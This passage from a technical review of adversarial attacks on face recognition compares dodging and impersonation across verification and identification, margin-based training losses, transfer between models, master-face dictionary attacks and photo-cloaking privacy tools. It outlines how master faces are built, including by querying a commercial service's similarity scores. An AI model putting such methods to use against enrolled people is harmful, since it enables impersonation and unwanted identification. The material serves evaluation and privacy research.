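| None | 6.7% | 14.8% | 19.7% |
| TIP-IM | 12.3% | 30.7% | 40.2% |
| AMT-GAN | 44.0% | 76.0% | 81.9% |
| 3DAM-GAN | 82.1% | 97.8% | 98.4% |

On FaceNet, the search is easier to dodge than verification at the looser threshold but harder at the stricter 0.1% setting. The reversal at 0.1% holds for all eight methods on both datasets, and the first row shows the same order with no attack. Which task is easier to dodge therefore depends largely on the threshold and the gallery. FaceNet is an extreme case, since its threshold rises from 0.409 to 0.591 between the two settings. On the other three networks, the CelebA-HQ search stayed easier to dodge than verification even at 0.1%.

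Kwon and Zhang (2025), in *MASQUE*, repeated the comparison with newer methods on the same four network types. MASQUE uses an image generator to paint makeup that the user describes in words. They tested 100 people from each of two datasets, with one gallery photograph per person and a false match rate of 1%. On average, all seven method variants dodged identification more often than verification. Across the 28 combinations of method and network, identification was easier to dodge in 27 on CelebA-HQ but in only 15 on VGG-Face2-HQ.

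Errors on unaltered photographs contribute to this. MobileFace failed to identify 40% of the unaltered CelebA-HQ faces but failed to verify only 10%, so every method's success rate started 30 points higher in identification. The correction below counts only photographs that the system recognized before the attack, on the assumption that it still missed the others afterwards.

| Method | Search, as reported | Verification, as reported | Search, corrected | Verification, corrected |
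|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip2Protect, impersonation version | 29.9% | 18.9% | 15% | 7% |
| TIP-IM | 66.4% | 49.6% | 59% | 43% |
| MASQUE with a guide image | 85.5% | 84.9% | 82% | 83% |

Even without the attack, the networks would have missed more than half of the faces reported as successes for the first method in each task. For MASQUE, the difference between the tasks disappears. With 100 people per dataset, gaps of a few points mean little.

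*Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) reports results for both tasks, but under different conditions. One identification test uses a budget of 8 levels and MegaFace images, while the verification test uses 12 levels and CelebA-HQ. These settings make sense for comparing each method with its competitors, but the results can't show which task is more robust.

### FACESEC's open-set and closed-set systems

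Tong and colleagues concluded from FACESEC that open-set systems are more vulnerable than closed-set ones. The open-set systems perform verification, while the closed-set ones classify faces among 100 people. The table shows how often dodging succeeded when the attacker knew neither the network architecture nor the training data.

| Alteration | VGGFace, closed-set | VGGFace, open-set | FaceNet, closed-set | FaceNet, open-set |
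|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | 40% | 26% | 83% | 55% |
| Stickers | 5% | 56% | 1% | 13% |
| Glasses | 23% | 79% | 13% | 54% |
| Face mask | 26% | 67% | 30% | 62% |

The conclusion holds for the three kinds of visible object but not for pixel noise, which transferred better to the classifiers. Each result comes from about 100 photographs, and all eight differences are larger than sampling error would normally produce.

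Tong and colleagues also tested perturbations that were each applied to 20 photographs, this time with full knowledge of the model. The open-set system was more vulnerable in 18 of 20 combinations of model and alteration. One exception was again pixel noise on FaceNet, which succeeded 2% of the time against the open-set system and 21% against the other system. The second was stickers on one ArcFace model, which had a success rate of zero against both systems. The open-set zero may well be an error, because success on that model dropped from 100% with ten photographs to 0% with 20, while success on the two other ArcFace models stayed at 97% or more.

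These results can't show that the type of task caused the difference, because several other things changed with it:

- The classifiers had trained on the people under attack, and the verification systems had not.
- The classifier test used photographs from VGGFace2, and the verification test used LFW.
- The attack on a classifier maximized its classification error, while the attack on a verification system maximized the distance between two embeddings.
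- Verification used a threshold. A classifier has none, so a dodge requires another person's class to score highest.

The last difference may explain why visible objects worked so well against verification. Glasses hide part of the face whatever their colours, so even if the adversarial pattern fails to transfer, they can lower the person's score below a strict threshold. In a classifier, the right person's score can fall just as far and still be the highest. Testing plain glasses of the same shape would show how much of the 79% comes from the pattern.

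A cleaner experiment would use one network and one set of altered photographs. To test verification, the evaluator would compare each photograph with a stored picture of the same person. To test identification, the evaluator would search a gallery containing that picture, first without a threshold and then with one. Any difference in the results would come from the decision rule.

### When dodging is easier than impersonation

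The common claim that dodging is easier than impersonation follows from the definitions for a closed-set search that includes the attacker. When the target ranks first, the attacker does not, so every successful impersonation is also a successful dodge. The smallest change needed to dodge is therefore no larger than the smallest needed to impersonate. The same holds for an open-set search that returns only its best match.

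Dodging was easier than impersonation in both experiments. In the identification test by Dong and colleagues, dodging needed about half to two thirds as much squared distortion as impersonation. Against FACESEC's classifiers, pixel noise made without knowledge of the model succeeded in 40% to 87% of dodging attempts and 11% to 23% of impersonation attempts.

In verification, a successful impersonation does not guarantee a successful dodge, because an image can match two people. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with ordinary image classification, where a successful impersonation typically implies a successful dodge. In the verification test by Dong and colleagues, impersonation required less distortion than dodging for all three models. The same was true of a white-box attack on CosFace, with squared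 distortions of 8 millionths for impersonation and 17 millionths for dodging. Most models in RobFR showed a similar pattern.

Which goal is easier in verification depends on where the threshold lies between two scores: the one an honest user normally gets and the one a stranger gets. If a stranger scores 0 and the user's unaltered photograph scores $s$, the two goals need equal turns at the threshold

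$$\theta^*=\cos\left(\frac{90^\circ+\arccos s}{2}\right)$$

Below $\theta^*$, impersonation needs the smaller turn. Above it, dodging does.

| Score of the unaltered photograph, $s$ | Threshold at which the goals are equally hard, $\theta^*$ |
|---|---|
| 0.45 (poor reference photograph) | 0.23 |
| 0.65 (ordinary reference photograph) | 0.35 |
| 1.00 (the photograph being altered) | 0.71 |

At the public ArcFace threshold of 0.284, impersonation is easier than dodging when the user's reference photograph is ordinary, but dodging would be easier if that photograph were poor. Comparing an altered image with its own original, as in the last row, makes dodging look harder than impersonation at almost any realistic threshold. *FairDeFace* (2025), a framework for testing tools that disguise faces, has one verification test that assumes the person trying to recognize the face has the original of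 the altered photograph, and another that assumes they have only other photographs.

Results from Lyu and colleagues show the reversal on a single network. Against IRSE50, their makeup attack achieved the following success rates on CelebA-HQ:

| False match rate | Impersonation | Dodging |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89.4% | 60.4% |
| 0.1% | 69.6% | 81.7% |

The two goals were tested on different samples of photographs, but changing the threshold moved their rates in opposite directions, as expected. Impersonation would look like the easier goal in a test run only at 1%, but the harder one in a test run only at 0.1%.

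The attack's objective also affects its dodging rate. Lyu and colleagues trained their generator to impersonate, so its dodging rate is a by-product. Kwon and Zhang tested both versions of Clip2Protect, another makeup method. In searches of CelebA-HQ with the IR152 network, the impersonation version dodged recognition in 31% of attempts and the dodging version in 75%. On VGG-Face2-HQ, the rate was only 18% for both versions, against 13% for unaltered photographs. A low dodging rate may therefore mean only that the attack was designed for another goal.

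This distinction matters for privacy tools, whose users want to avoid being recognized as themselves. *Flux-Guard* (2026) requires a protected image to deceive both verification and identification, but its stated condition for verification is that the image reaches the threshold against a chosen target. An image can meet that condition and still match its owner. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) points out that someone could then find the real person by checking the two best matches instead of only the best one.

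A longer candidate list further weakens the measure of impersonation. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2025) evaluates impersonation in a search by a "Rank-N" success rate, based on the target's place in the ranking. When $N$ is greater than 1, the target can be on the list while the attacker is still the top match. Lyu and colleagues instead count protection as successful at rank-5 only if none of the five best matches shows the person. Rank-5 success is therefore easier to achieve than rank-1 success under the first definition and harder under the second.

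### What an evaluator should report

An evaluator should report each attack success rate with the task, the attack's goal, and the failure rate on the same photographs before the attack. For verification, the report should also include the threshold and its false match rate. For closed-set identification, it should include the number of people in the gallery and the number of photographs of each. For open-set identification, it should include the threshold, its false positive identification rate, and the same two gallery numbers.

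To compare verification and identification, the evaluator should compute one set of altered images and score it under every decision rule. This requires saving each image's similarity to the whole gallery before and after the attack. The stored photograph of the attacker must also differ from the one that was altered. For dodging, the evaluator should compare rank-1 accuracy with recall on same-person pairs rather than with AUC or accuracy on balanced pairs. For impersonation, the evaluator should also report the share of successful images that still match the attacker.

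In this format, the Amazon result would read: "Dodging with pixel changes of up to about 8 levels out of 255 raised the share of missed matches from 9% to 70% in verification at a threshold of 0.5, and from 18% to 84% in a closed-set search of 500 people with one photograph each." The next sentence should give the false match rate at that threshold, although 500 different-person pairs are too few to measure a low rate.

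## Whether margin-based losses make a model more robust

Most developers of modern face models use margin-based losses, which require extra separation between identities. According to the survey *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), models trained this way achieve most of the best current results. A comparison on a single network architecture gives little support for the idea that the extra separation also makes a model harder to attack. Compared with a loss without a margin, two popular margin losses made dodging slightly harder and impersonation easier.

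### How the losses work

During training, the last layer of the network holds one vector for each person in the training data, called a class centre. Training turns each photograph's embedding towards its own person's centre and away from the others. If embeddings and centres have length 1, the score for person $j$ is the cosine of the angle $\theta_j$ between the embedding and centre $j$. The softmax loss for a photograph of person $y$ is then

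$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos\theta_y}}{e^{s\cos\theta_y}+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the right person, and the loss approaches zero as this probability approaches 1. The scale $s$ stretches the narrow range of the cosine. Without it, thousands of wrong centres would together outweigh even a perfect target score of 1.

Deng, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *ArcFace*, argue that softmax training separates the people in the training data but does not separate new people well enough. The three best-known margin losses therefore replace the target score $\cos\theta_y$ with a lower one:

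$$\text{SphereFace: }\cos(m\,\theta_y)\qquad\text{CosFace: }\cos\theta_y-m\qquad\text{ArcFace: }\cos(\theta_y+m)$$

The scores for all the other people stay the same, so a photograph has to lie closer to its own centre to reach the same loss.

An example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a photograph lies 55 degrees from its centre, the scale is 64, embeddings have 512 numbers, and the training data contains 85,742 people, as in a cleaned version of the MS-Celeb-1M collection. Zhang, Herdade and colleagues, in *Unifying Margin-Based Softmax Losses in Face Recognition*, estimate the sum over the wrong people, for $C$ people and $d$ numbers, as

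$$\sum_{j\ne y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}\approx(C-1)\,e^{s^2/(2d)}$$

which is about 4.7 million here. A target score of 0.24 then gives the right person a probability of 50%. The margins in the table are settings that Zhang and colleagues tested.

| Loss | Target score at 55° | Probability of the right person | Angle at which the probability is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no margin | 0.574 | almost 100% | 76° |
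| SphereFace, $m=1.35$ | 0.271 | 88% | 56° |
| CosFace, $m=0.35$ | 0.224 | 26% | 54° |
| ArcFace, $m=0.5$ radians (28.6°) | 0.111 | 0.03% | 47° |

Without a margin, the loss for a photograph whose embedding is 55 degrees from its class centre is practically zero, so training hardly moves it any closer. CosFace and ArcFace add a margin that keeps the loss large at that angle, so training continues to move the embedding towards the centre. The margin applies only during training, and a finished system compares embeddings by plain cosine similarity.

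A larger penalty does not necessarily produce a more accurate model. On MegaFace with a million distractor images, Zhang and colleagues measured rank-1 accuracies of 98.4% for ArcFace, 98.2% for CosFace and 96.5% for SphereFace after a short training schedule. With longer training, ArcFace reached 98.8%, CosFace reached 98.9%, and a new margin that shrinks the cosine by a constant factor also reached 98.8%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the margins are fundamentally alike but differ in how hard they are to train. Deng and colleagues also describe the original SphereFace as hard to train, because its whole-number multipliers made training so unstable that its developers had to mix in the ordinary softmax loss.

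Triplet loss, which predates these methods, has no class centres. It compares a photograph $a$ with another photograph $p$ of the same person and a photograph $n$ of someone else:

$$L=\max\big(0,\;D(a,p)-D(a,n)+m\big)$$

where $D$ is the squared distance between two embeddings. If the distances are 0.6 and 0.7 and the margin is 0.35, the loss is 0.25, and it reaches zero only when the stranger is at least 0.35 farther away than the matching photograph. The number of possible triplets grows explosively with the size of the dataset, so developers have to choose informative ones. In an earlier version of the ArcFace paper, *ArcFace* (2018), triplet loss scored 91.9% on the frontal-to-profile test CFP-FP, below the 94.4% of plain softmax on the same network.

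MagFace and AdaFace vary the margin from one photograph to the next. Both use the length of the embedding before scaling, because *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints* (2026) and other work associate short embeddings with difficult images. Babnik, Boutros and colleagues, in *FunFace*, write AdaFace's target score as

$$\cos(\theta_y-m\,n)-(m+m\,n)$$

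where $n$ runs from −1 for unusually short embeddings to 1 for unusually long ones. At $n=-1$ the formula is the same as ArcFace's, and at $n=0$ it is the same as CosFace's. With $m=0.4$ and an angle of 55 degrees, the target score is 0.21 for a very short embedding, 0.17 for an average one and 0.05 for a very long one. A clear photograph far from its centre therefore gets the largest penalty, and an unrecognizable one has less influence on training.

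### Why a wider gap does not guarantee robustness

The argument for robustness is that an attacker has to move an embedding farther if the gap between identities is wider. But the attacker changes pixels, and the loss does not limit how far a small pixel change can move the embedding. As a rough approximation,

$$\text{smallest successful change}\approx\frac{\text{turn needed to cross the threshold}}{\text{turn per unit of pixel change}}$$

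A margin-based loss can widen the gap between identities and still make a model easier to attack, if training also makes the embedding more sensitive to pixel changes. Suppose an attack must turn an embedding by 20 degrees to change the model's decision, and each level of pixel change turns it by 10 degrees. The attack then needs two levels. If training with a margin raises the required turn to 30 degrees but also raises the sensitivity to 20 degrees per level, the attack needs only 1.5 levels.

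Geometry also limits how much a margin can hinder impersonation. The average cosine between $C$ unit vectors cannot fall below $-1/(C-1)$, so with 85,742 centres the average angle between people cannot noticeably exceed 90 degrees, which is already the average angle between random directions. A margin can separate lookalikes and tighten the cluster of each person's photographs, but an impersonator who starts from a typical stranger's face has about the same distance to cover as without the margin.

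A margin can help if training applies it to attacked images. *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization* (2019) did this and made attacks less successful, but slightly lowered accuracy.

### Five losses on one backbone

The most useful test of the idea comes from RobFR, in which Yang and colleagues compared five losses on the same backbone. The backbone, which computes the embedding, was IResNet50 with 43.6 million parameters. One of the losses, AM-Softmax, has the same formula as CosFace.

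The table gives the median of the smallest l2 changes that succeeded with C&W, the strongest white-box attack in the benchmark. The changes are in pixel levels, normalized for image size. The thresholds are cosines converted from squared distances.

| Loss | Dodging | Impersonation | Threshold (cosine) | Threshold (angle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 70.0° |
| SphereFace | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 68.8° |
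| AM-Softmax | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 62.7° |
| CosFace | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 77.1° |
| ArcFace | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 73.9° |

Compared with softmax, all four margin-based losses made impersonation easier, but their effects on dodging were mixed. CosFace lowered the change needed for impersonation by 23% and raised the change needed for dodging by 9%. For ArcFace, the figures were 13% and 4%. SphereFace and AM-Softmax made both attacks easier.

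The thresholds explain part of this pattern. The CosFace and ArcFace models have looser thresholds than the softmax model, which makes dodging harder and impersonation easier. The order of the models in dodging matches the order of their thresholds, except that SphereFace and AM-Softmax are swapped.

For impersonation, if a stranger's embedding starts at 90 degrees from the target's, the attack has to turn it by 90 degrees minus the threshold angle. A rough correction is to divide that turn by the measured pixel change, which estimates the model's sensitivity.

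| Loss | Turn needed for impersonation | Estimated turn per level |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 20.0° | 28° |
| SphereFace | 21.2° | 34° |
| AM-Softmax | 27.3° | 56° |
| CosFace | 12.9° | 24° |
| ArcFace | 16.1° | 26° |

By this estimate, the CosFace and ArcFace models are slightly less sensitive to pixel changes than the softmax model, and they are easier to impersonate because their thresholds are looser. At a stricter threshold, the order could change. AM-Softmax has the strictest threshold of the five, which should make it the hardest to impersonate, yet impersonating it takes the smallest pixel change. Its embeddings appear to move about twice as far per level as those of the softmax model. The estimate assumes a starting angle of 90 degrees, which may fit some models better than others.

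AM-Softmax and CosFace have identical loss formulas, so the gap between their results must come from something else, such as the size of the margin or the details of training. The gap is 0.11 levels in dodging and 0.06 in impersonation. CosFace's advantage over softmax in dodging is only 0.07, so it could easily come from such differences. Its disadvantage in impersonation is 0.16, which is harder to explain that way. Training several networks with each loss on the same data and comparing them at the same false match rate would be a firmer test.

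### Whether impersonation is harder than dodging

Yang and colleagues conclude that impersonation is harder than dodging. But in their white-box tests of ordinary models, impersonation was harder only against FaceNet, which uses triplet loss and has a fairly strict threshold (a cosine of 0.42).

Their conclusion fits transfer attacks better. When they sent images computed on public models to Microsoft's service, dodging succeeded in 76.7% of attempts and impersonation in 65.0%. Li and Shao found the same on networks with the same IResNet50 backbone but different losses. Across the 12 pairings of softmax, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace, the momentum attack MIM succeeded on average in 96% of dodging attempts and 81% of impersonation attempts.

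In a transfer attack, the attacker can use the whole perturbation budget, but the perturbation has to work on a model that is sensitive to different changes. This favours dodging, which does not require moving the embedding in one particular direction.

### Backbone size and transfer between models

RobFR also contains eight models that share the CosFace loss but have different backbones. Yang and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more than the loss and that larger networks are more resistant. Two of the models have the same threshold, so they are easy to compare. Attacks on ShuffleNetV2, which has 1.8 million parameters, needed changes of 0.61 levels for dodging and 0.43 for impersonation. Attacks on the IResNet50 model needed 0.85 and 0.55, which is 39% and 28% more.

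The number of parameters is an imperfect guide, however. MobileFace is the smallest of the models, with 1.2 million parameters, but needed larger changes for both goals than MobileNet, which has three times as many. The claim that the backbone matters more than the loss also holds only for dodging:

| What varies | Range for dodging | Range for impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone, with the CosFace loss | 0.59 to 0.85 | 0.39 to 0.55 |
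| Loss, with the IResNet50 backbone | 0.70 to 0.85 | 0.49 to 0.71 |

For impersonation, the choice of loss made the larger difference, and plain softmax did best.

The loss also affects which models share weaknesses. Yang and colleagues found that attacks transferred well among models trained with AM-Softmax, CosFace and ArcFace, all of which add or subtract a constant margin. Li and Shao's experiment shows this more clearly because all the models had the same backbone. The table gives their impersonation success rates for MIM with a budget of 8 levels.

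| Attack computed on | Softmax target | SphereFace target | CosFace target | ArcFace target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | – | 92.7% | 86.4% | 91.9% |
| SphereFace | 83.3% | – | 66.1% | 75.1% |
| CosFace | 62.5% | 56.5% | – | 99.5% |
| ArcFace | 81.5% | 74.1% | 99.9% | – |

Attacks transferred almost perfectly between the CosFace and ArcFace models, but images computed on the CosFace model worked against the SphereFace model only a little more than half the time. Attacks computed on the softmax model worked best overall, with an average success rate of 90%, so an evaluator who computes attacks only on margin-based models may underestimate the risk to models with other losses.

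A similar loss helps the attacker much less when the backbones differ. Between the public CosFace and ArcFace models, which have different backbones, attack success fell to 50% in one direction and 63% in the other. It was 74% and 81% between the public SphereFace and CosFace models, which have different losses but the same 20-layer backbone in RobFR.

Tong and colleagues also found that architecture affected how often attacks transferred between models. Dodging images computed on a FaceNet model succeeded in 94% of attempts against another FaceNet model trained on different data. Among three ArcFace systems with the same loss and training data but backbones of different depths, transferred images succeeded only around 50% of the time.

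Yang and colleagues suggest varying both the backbone and the loss to limit how well attacks transfer between models. In their tests, attacks computed on FaceNet transferred worst to the other models. FaceNet differs from those models in its backbone as well as its triplet loss, so the result does not show which difference reduced transfer.

### Why FACESEC found ArcFace more robust

FACESEC (Tong et al.) appears to contradict RobFR (Yang et al.). FACESEC reports that "the ArcFace architecture tends to be more robust than the others", while RobFR finds that ArcFace and CosFace do not substantially improve robustness.

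The two benchmarks made different comparisons. In FACESEC, the backbone and the training data changed along with the loss:

| System | Loss | Backbone | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | Triplet | VGGFace | VGGFace |
| FaceNet | Triplet | InceptionResNet | CASIA-WebFace |
| ArcFace18, 50 and 101 | ArcFace | IResNet18, 50 and 101 | MS-Celeb-1M |

Much of the evidence for ArcFace also comes from classifiers that no longer used the ArcFace loss. To build them, Tong and colleagues started from the finished networks, added a new layer with 100 outputs, one for each person, and continued training with an ordinary softmax loss. These are some of their dodging success rates:

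| Attack on the classifier | VGGFace | FaceNet | ArcFace18 | ArcFace50 | ArcFace101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise, no knowledge of the system | 40% | 83% | 87% | 87% | 81% |
| Glasses, no knowledge | 23% | 13% | 6% | 9% | 3% |
| Glasses, architecture known | 70% | 90% | 44% | 44% | 26% |
| One glasses pattern for 10 photographs, full knowledge | 52% | 100% | 44% | 38% | 19% |
| One mask pattern for 20 photographs, full knowledge | 56% | 91% | 67% | 72% | 67% |

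The ArcFace systems did best against glasses. Against pixel noise from an attacker with no knowledge of the system, they did no better than FaceNet and much worse than VGGFace. VGGFace also did better against the shared mask pattern.

Network depth explains some of the ArcFace results. When an attacker with full knowledge tried to impersonate someone, adversarial stickers succeeded in 94% of attempts against ArcFace18, 58% against ArcFace50 and 50% against ArcFace101. All three were originally trained with the same loss and data, so the difference supports RobFR's finding that larger backbones are more resistant. With face masks, the rates were 77%, 60% and 73%, so more depth did not always help.

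In RobFR's C&W test, a strong backbone trained without any margin was enough to match the public ArcFace model. Among the four public models, ArcFace took the largest changes to fool, 0.79 levels for dodging and 0.64 for impersonation, compared with 0.54 and 0.61 for FaceNet. The plain softmax model on IResNet50 took 0.78 and 0.71, which is about the same as ArcFace for dodging and more for impersonation. ArcFace's lead among the public models therefore may not be due to its loss.

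### Newer losses and transformers

Recent attack studies include some newer losses but rarely isolate their effect. *Ghost Attack* (2026), which uses optical illusions for impersonation, tests ArcFace, MagFace, AdaFace and VGG-Face models, but these models also differ in backbone and training data. *Adv-TGD* still reports success on older target models such as IR152, IRSE50 and MobileFace. Babnik and colleagues extend AdaFace with an estimate of how useful each photograph is for recognition and test the new loss on nine accuracy benchmarks, including low-quality surveillance and drone images. Better accuracy on blurred faces is weak evidence of robustness to deliberate attacks.

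The results from OODFace, which tests models against everyday disturbances, show why. Kang and colleagues tested RobFR's five IResNet50 models and several newer ones. The table gives the models' average accuracy on LFW over all 20 corruptions and over the five kinds of random noise alone.

| Model | All corruptions | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 91.2% | 79.0% |
| SphereFace | 90.7% | 78.1% |
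| AM-Softmax | 93.0% | 88.3% |
| CosFace | 93.9% | 87.4% |
| ArcFace | 93.3% | 85.1% |

Here the constant margins helped, by about two to three percentage points overall. Roughly three quarters of the gap between CosFace and softmax comes from the five noise tests. AM-Softmax did best of the five losses against random noise, but in RobFR it took the smallest change to the image for an impersonation attack on it to succeed, so doing well against noise did not protect it from a deliberate attack.

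AdaFace had the highest average of all 19 models, 95.2%. Kang and colleagues attribute this to its adaptive margin, but their data make that hard to confirm. The public ArcFace model also scored 95.2%, while the ArcFace model on IResNet50 scored 93.3%. These two models use the same loss, yet their scores differ by as much as the adaptive margin is supposed to explain.

TransFace, the only one of these models that Kang and colleagues identify as a transformer, averaged 94.6%. A transformer splits an image into patches and relates every patch to every other, whereas a convolutional network applies local filters. TransFace did better than the IResNet50 models from RobFR but slightly worse than AdaFace and the public ArcFace model, so the result shows no clear advantage for either design.

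The best controlled evidence on deliberate attacks comes from general image classification. According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), Bai and colleagues gave a transformer and a convolutional network of similar size the same training in 2021 and found them equally robust to adversarial attacks. This overturned earlier claims based on unequal training. The transformer did better only on unusual or corrupted images. A comparison of face models could be misleading in the same way if a new transformer also has more training data, a newer loss or a different threshold than the older network.

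## Attacks that depend on the gallery

Most attacks described so far involve only the attacker and perhaps a target. Two other kinds depend on what the gallery contains. A master face is an image built to match many enrolled people, so its success depends on who is enrolled. Privacy tools alter photographs so that a search fails to find the person in them. How well the tools work depends on which of that person's photographs the searcher has enrolled.

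### Faces built to match many people

An attacker who knows nothing about the owner of an account can try strangers' faces. At a false match rate of 0.1%, nine random faces would together match about 0.9% of accounts. A master face does better than a random one if embeddings cluster, because one point can then lie within the threshold of many people. Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* that master faces come from dense areas of the embedding space.

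*Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf, 2021) used StyleGAN, a network that generates realistic portraits, to search for master faces, which each match many people. An evolutionary algorithm varied StyleGAN's input and kept the portraits that matched the most people in the LFW dataset. After each search, the software removed everyone the new face matched and searched again on the rest. Together, nine faces matched 40% to 60% of the 5,749 people, depending on the face recognition model.

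Finding embeddings that matched many people was easier than turning them into faces. For the Dlib model, nine points in the embedding space together matched about 92% of the people. Shmelkin and colleagues trained a network to convert those points into images, but Dlib's detector found a face in only two of the nine, and the best image matched about 2% of the people.

The DodgePersonation attack in *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* avoids this problem by starting from a real photograph. It sorts the embeddings of the people it aims to match into clusters, one for each attack face. For each cluster, it searches for a point that matches as many members as possible, then changes the photograph's pixels, within a limit, until its embedding is close to that point.

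Nine altered copies of one photograph of Albert Einstein matched 57.27% of LFW's 5,749 people. The nine copies look identical to a casual observer. A different photograph of him gave 58.5%, compared with 43.82% for nine of the earlier generated faces on the same network. Eighty copies matched more than 90% of the people.

These figures come from a white-box attack on FaceNet at a nominal false match rate of 0.1%. The researchers set the threshold using only 1,100 different-person pairs, which allows about one false match, so the true rate could be as high as 0.5%. Even at that rate, nine random faces would match only about 4% of the people, so the attack does much better than random faces, though exactly how much better is uncertain.

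The attacker does not need to know exactly who is enrolled. Ten faces computed for 2,500 people matched 60.2% of them and 56.9% of another 2,500 people. Avoiding matches with particular people is harder. When the attack had 1,000 people to match and 500 to avoid, it matched 54.7% of the first group but also 30.2% of the second. Increasing the required distance from the second group by 3% reduced matches to 3.0% of that group and 42.3% of the first.

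### Newer models and stricter thresholds

*On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum et al., 2022) tested published master faces on six newer models, including ArcFace and MagFace. The images came from Shmelkin's group and an earlier project by Nguyen's group. The table gives the average share of people in LFW that a single master face matched, as a range across the six models.

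| False match rate | Nguyen's group | Shmelkin's group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6–5.8% | 0.9–1.1% |
| 1% | 0.20–0.60% | 0.21–0.48% |
| 0.1% | 0.01–0.05% | 0.03–0.07% |
| 0.01% | 0–0.01% | 0.02% |

The false match rate is roughly the share of people a random stranger's face would match, so the master faces in the first three rows did worse than a random stranger's face. Coverage at a false match rate of 0.1% was at most 0.31% across the three datasets tested. Shmelkin's group had reported coverage of 17% to 22% at that rate, on people not used in the search.

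The two results are compatible, because Shmelkin's group computed each face for the model it attacked and did not claim that the faces would work on other models. Terhörst and colleagues also calculated that master faces would be almost useless against a model that separated everyone perfectly. They extrapolated this from spaces of 3 to 10 dimensions, and real models do not separate people perfectly.

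An attacker can reduce the transfer problem by buying access to the commercial face comparison service that the target system uses. In *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the service's similarity scores for pairs of their own images to work out the embeddings' relative positions, which is enough to find points that cover many people. They then reconstructed faces for those points with the score-based method of Kim and colleagues. Queries to Amazon's service cost about $100.

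The table gives the share of LFW photographs that at least one of the submitted faces matched.

| Model | False match rate | Faces tried | Random faces | Master faces | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace | 0.01% | 5 | 0.054% | 0.441% | 8.2 |
| ElasticFace | 0.001% | 5 | 0.008% | 0.076% | 9.5 |
| Amazon | 0.01% | 5 | 0.049% | 0.143% | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 0.01% | 30 | 0.294% | 0.817% | 2.8 |

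The largest ratio, 9.5, is imprecise because it rests on about six matches among roughly 7,700 photographs. The absolute rates are low for an attack on a single account, but in a search the chance of a match grows with the number of people in the gallery. By the gallery-size formula, five master faces would produce at least one match in an Amazon-based gallery of 1,000 people about 76% of the time, compared with 39% for five random faces. To keep the risk at the level of random faces, the operator would have to enrol about a third as many people or raise the threshold.

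A real gallery might contain more people from a dense area than LFW does, which would make a match more likely. A master face's appearance is a poor guide to whom it will match. The master faces computed for Amazon's service looked like white men but also matched women and people of other ethnicities. Paik and colleagues tested only digital images, but Nguyen and colleagues found that their master faces generally still worked in simulated presentation attacks.

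### Altering the photographs a searcher will enrol

Some companies build galleries from photographs that people post online. *Fawkes* (2020) introduced a tool that alters a user's photographs before the user posts them, so that a system built from the altered photographs fails to recognize a later, unaltered picture of the user. This is a form of data poisoning, meant to make the system's model associate the user with features that the user's real face lacks.

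Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, object that large systems usually use a fixed, pretrained network and do not train on each person they enrol. Their own tool therefore tries to move the embedding of each posted photograph away from its original position. For an original photograph $x$ and an altered one $x'$, LowKey solves

$$\max_{x'}\;\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[D_i(x,x')+D_i(x,B(x'))\big]-\alpha\,P(x,x')$$

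Here $D_i$ is the squared distance between the embeddings of the detected and aligned faces, as computed by the $i$th of $n=4$ substitute networks. $B$ blurs the image, and the blurred copy makes the change harder to remove by smoothing. $P$ measures how different the two photographs look, and $\alpha$ weights that difference.

Cherepanova and colleagues tested both tools on FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 people. They altered every gallery photograph of 100 of these people and searched with unaltered probes. The Amazon gallery also contained a million photographs of other people. The table shows how often the service found the right person.

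| Service and measure | Unaltered photographs | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, rank 1 | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, rank 50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, rank 1 | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

Rank-5 accuracy must lie between rank-1 and rank-50 accuracy, so LowKey kept the user out of Amazon's top five in somewhere between 97.6% and 99.4% of searches, and Fawkes in only 5.1% to 22.5%. Fawkes pushed the user out of first place in 22.5% of searches but off a list of 50 in only 5.1%, so a police officer reviewing such a list would usually still have seen the user.

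These results assume that the searcher has no unaltered photograph of the user. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) found in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that adding one to the gallery greatly reduced the protection, even when all the user's other photographs were altered. Their system returned the identity of the most similar gallery photograph, so one good match was enough to identify the user. The unaltered photograph could come from a friend's post or an old profile picture.

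### Altering the photograph used in the search

Other tools alter the probe. They suit someone who posts a photograph without a name and does not want a stranger to identify them by searching a gallery of ordinary pictures. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks*, developed one called TIP-IM. It moves the altered photograph $x'$ towards a target $t$ and away from the original $x$:

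$$\min_{x'}\;D(x',t)-D(x',x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x'-x\|_\infty\le 12$$

As before, $D$ is the squared distance between embeddings, and the limit is in pixel levels. At each step, the software can switch to whichever of ten targets helps most. Another term in the objective keeps the image looking natural.

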